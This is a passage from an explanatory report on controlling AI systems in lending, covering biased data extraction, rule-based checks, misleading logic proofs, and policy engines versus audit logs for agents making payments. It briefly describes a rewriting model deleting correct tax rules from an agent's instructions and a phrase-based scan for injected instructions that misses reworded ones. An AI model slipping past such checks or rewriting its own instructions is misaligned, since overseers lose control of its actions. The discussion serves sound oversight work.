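Accepting only permitted fields is a much stronger safeguard than removing the religion field, which left the name of the school in the application. A scorecard that receives only job history, debt payments, savings and missed payments can't use the school. For the March applicant, the lender could show that neither his religion nor his school was an input to the calculation, which it could never show from the filter's "pass".

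However, the model still extracts the four numbers. Suppose it misreads the starting date on 1% of payslips in general but on 4% of those from small religious employers, whose layouts it has rarely seen. A wrong figure of four months looks the same as a correct one, so every rule passes, yet people who work for mosques are refused loans more often. The lender still needs statistics to find this out, because it would have to compare a sample of the extracted dates with the payslips and calculate an error rate for each kind of employer.

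Rules help much less if the lender lets the model add a paragraph of advice, such as "Paying off your credit card would improve your chances more than waiting." Software can block forbidden words, confirm that any figures match the file and, if someone turns the sentence into a calculation, rerun the scorecard with the card paid off. But it can't determine whether the advice is fair to someone who would have to miss a rent payment to follow it. Allowing only sentences from an approved list would guarantee the wording, but not that a sentence suits the person who receives it. If the model writes freely, the lender must again rely on a filter with an error rate.

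### How fixed rules go wrong

Fixed code caused several of the failures that Wahi recorded. Two of the programs responsible were perfectly consistent. One was the program that entered 3 out of 5 for every missing score. The other converted reviewers' comments into labels, and marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was absent, even when the reviewer had described a violation. The rewriting model then deleted correct rules about tax clauses from an agent's instructions because they conflicted with the wrong labels.

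A consistent error can do more damage than a random one. If the lender's rule counts time in a job from the date of the latest contract, everyone whose employer renews contracts each year looks like a new employee, and reapplying won't help them. But a consistent error is easier to repair. Once one applicant complains, the lender can search its records for everyone in the same position and recalculate their scores, which it can't do with the 1,000 violations its filter misses.

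Rules also cover only what someone foresaw. Wahi's scan for instructions to read files looks for known phrases, so it misses instructions worded differently. Rules are hard to keep up to date, too. In the same system, the models' written guidance allowed four edits per change while the code rejected anything above two, so a model could follow its guidance exactly and still have its change rejected. A lender's staff manual and policy engine could easily disagree in the same way.

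Most worryingly, a proof could make a bad policy look respectable. If the lender's policy was to refuse everyone from a certain district, a logic checker would confirm that each refusal followed from the policy. An applicant who read that software had "mathematically verified" the decision might reasonably conclude that it was fair. The lender should therefore name the rule it checked, and an examiner should read that rule before giving any weight to the proof.

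### Why a log needs written limits

Many firms put an agent's limits in its prompt and rely on a complete log to show afterwards that it behaved properly. Christoph Bieselt of the firm Dayy argues against this in IT Finanzmagazin's *Ihr Audit-Log rettet Sie nicht* ("Your audit log won't save you", 2026). A log shows what happened, but an examiner may also ask which actions were possible and what ruled out the others. Bieselt gives no example of a supervisor rejecting a log for this reason, and a log may be all that a record-keeping rule requires. Still, his argument is convincing for agents that take actions.

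Suppose the lender's log shows that its agent paid €8,000 into an account that the applicant had opened the day before. If nobody specified which accounts the agent may pay, the examiner can't say whether this was a violation, however detailed the log is. But if a policy engine approved the payment, the examiner can read the rule, rerun it on the same request and judge whether it was strict enough. Rerunning the rule takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require a particular chip. The examiner can also test a payment limit by having the agent request one euro more than it allows.
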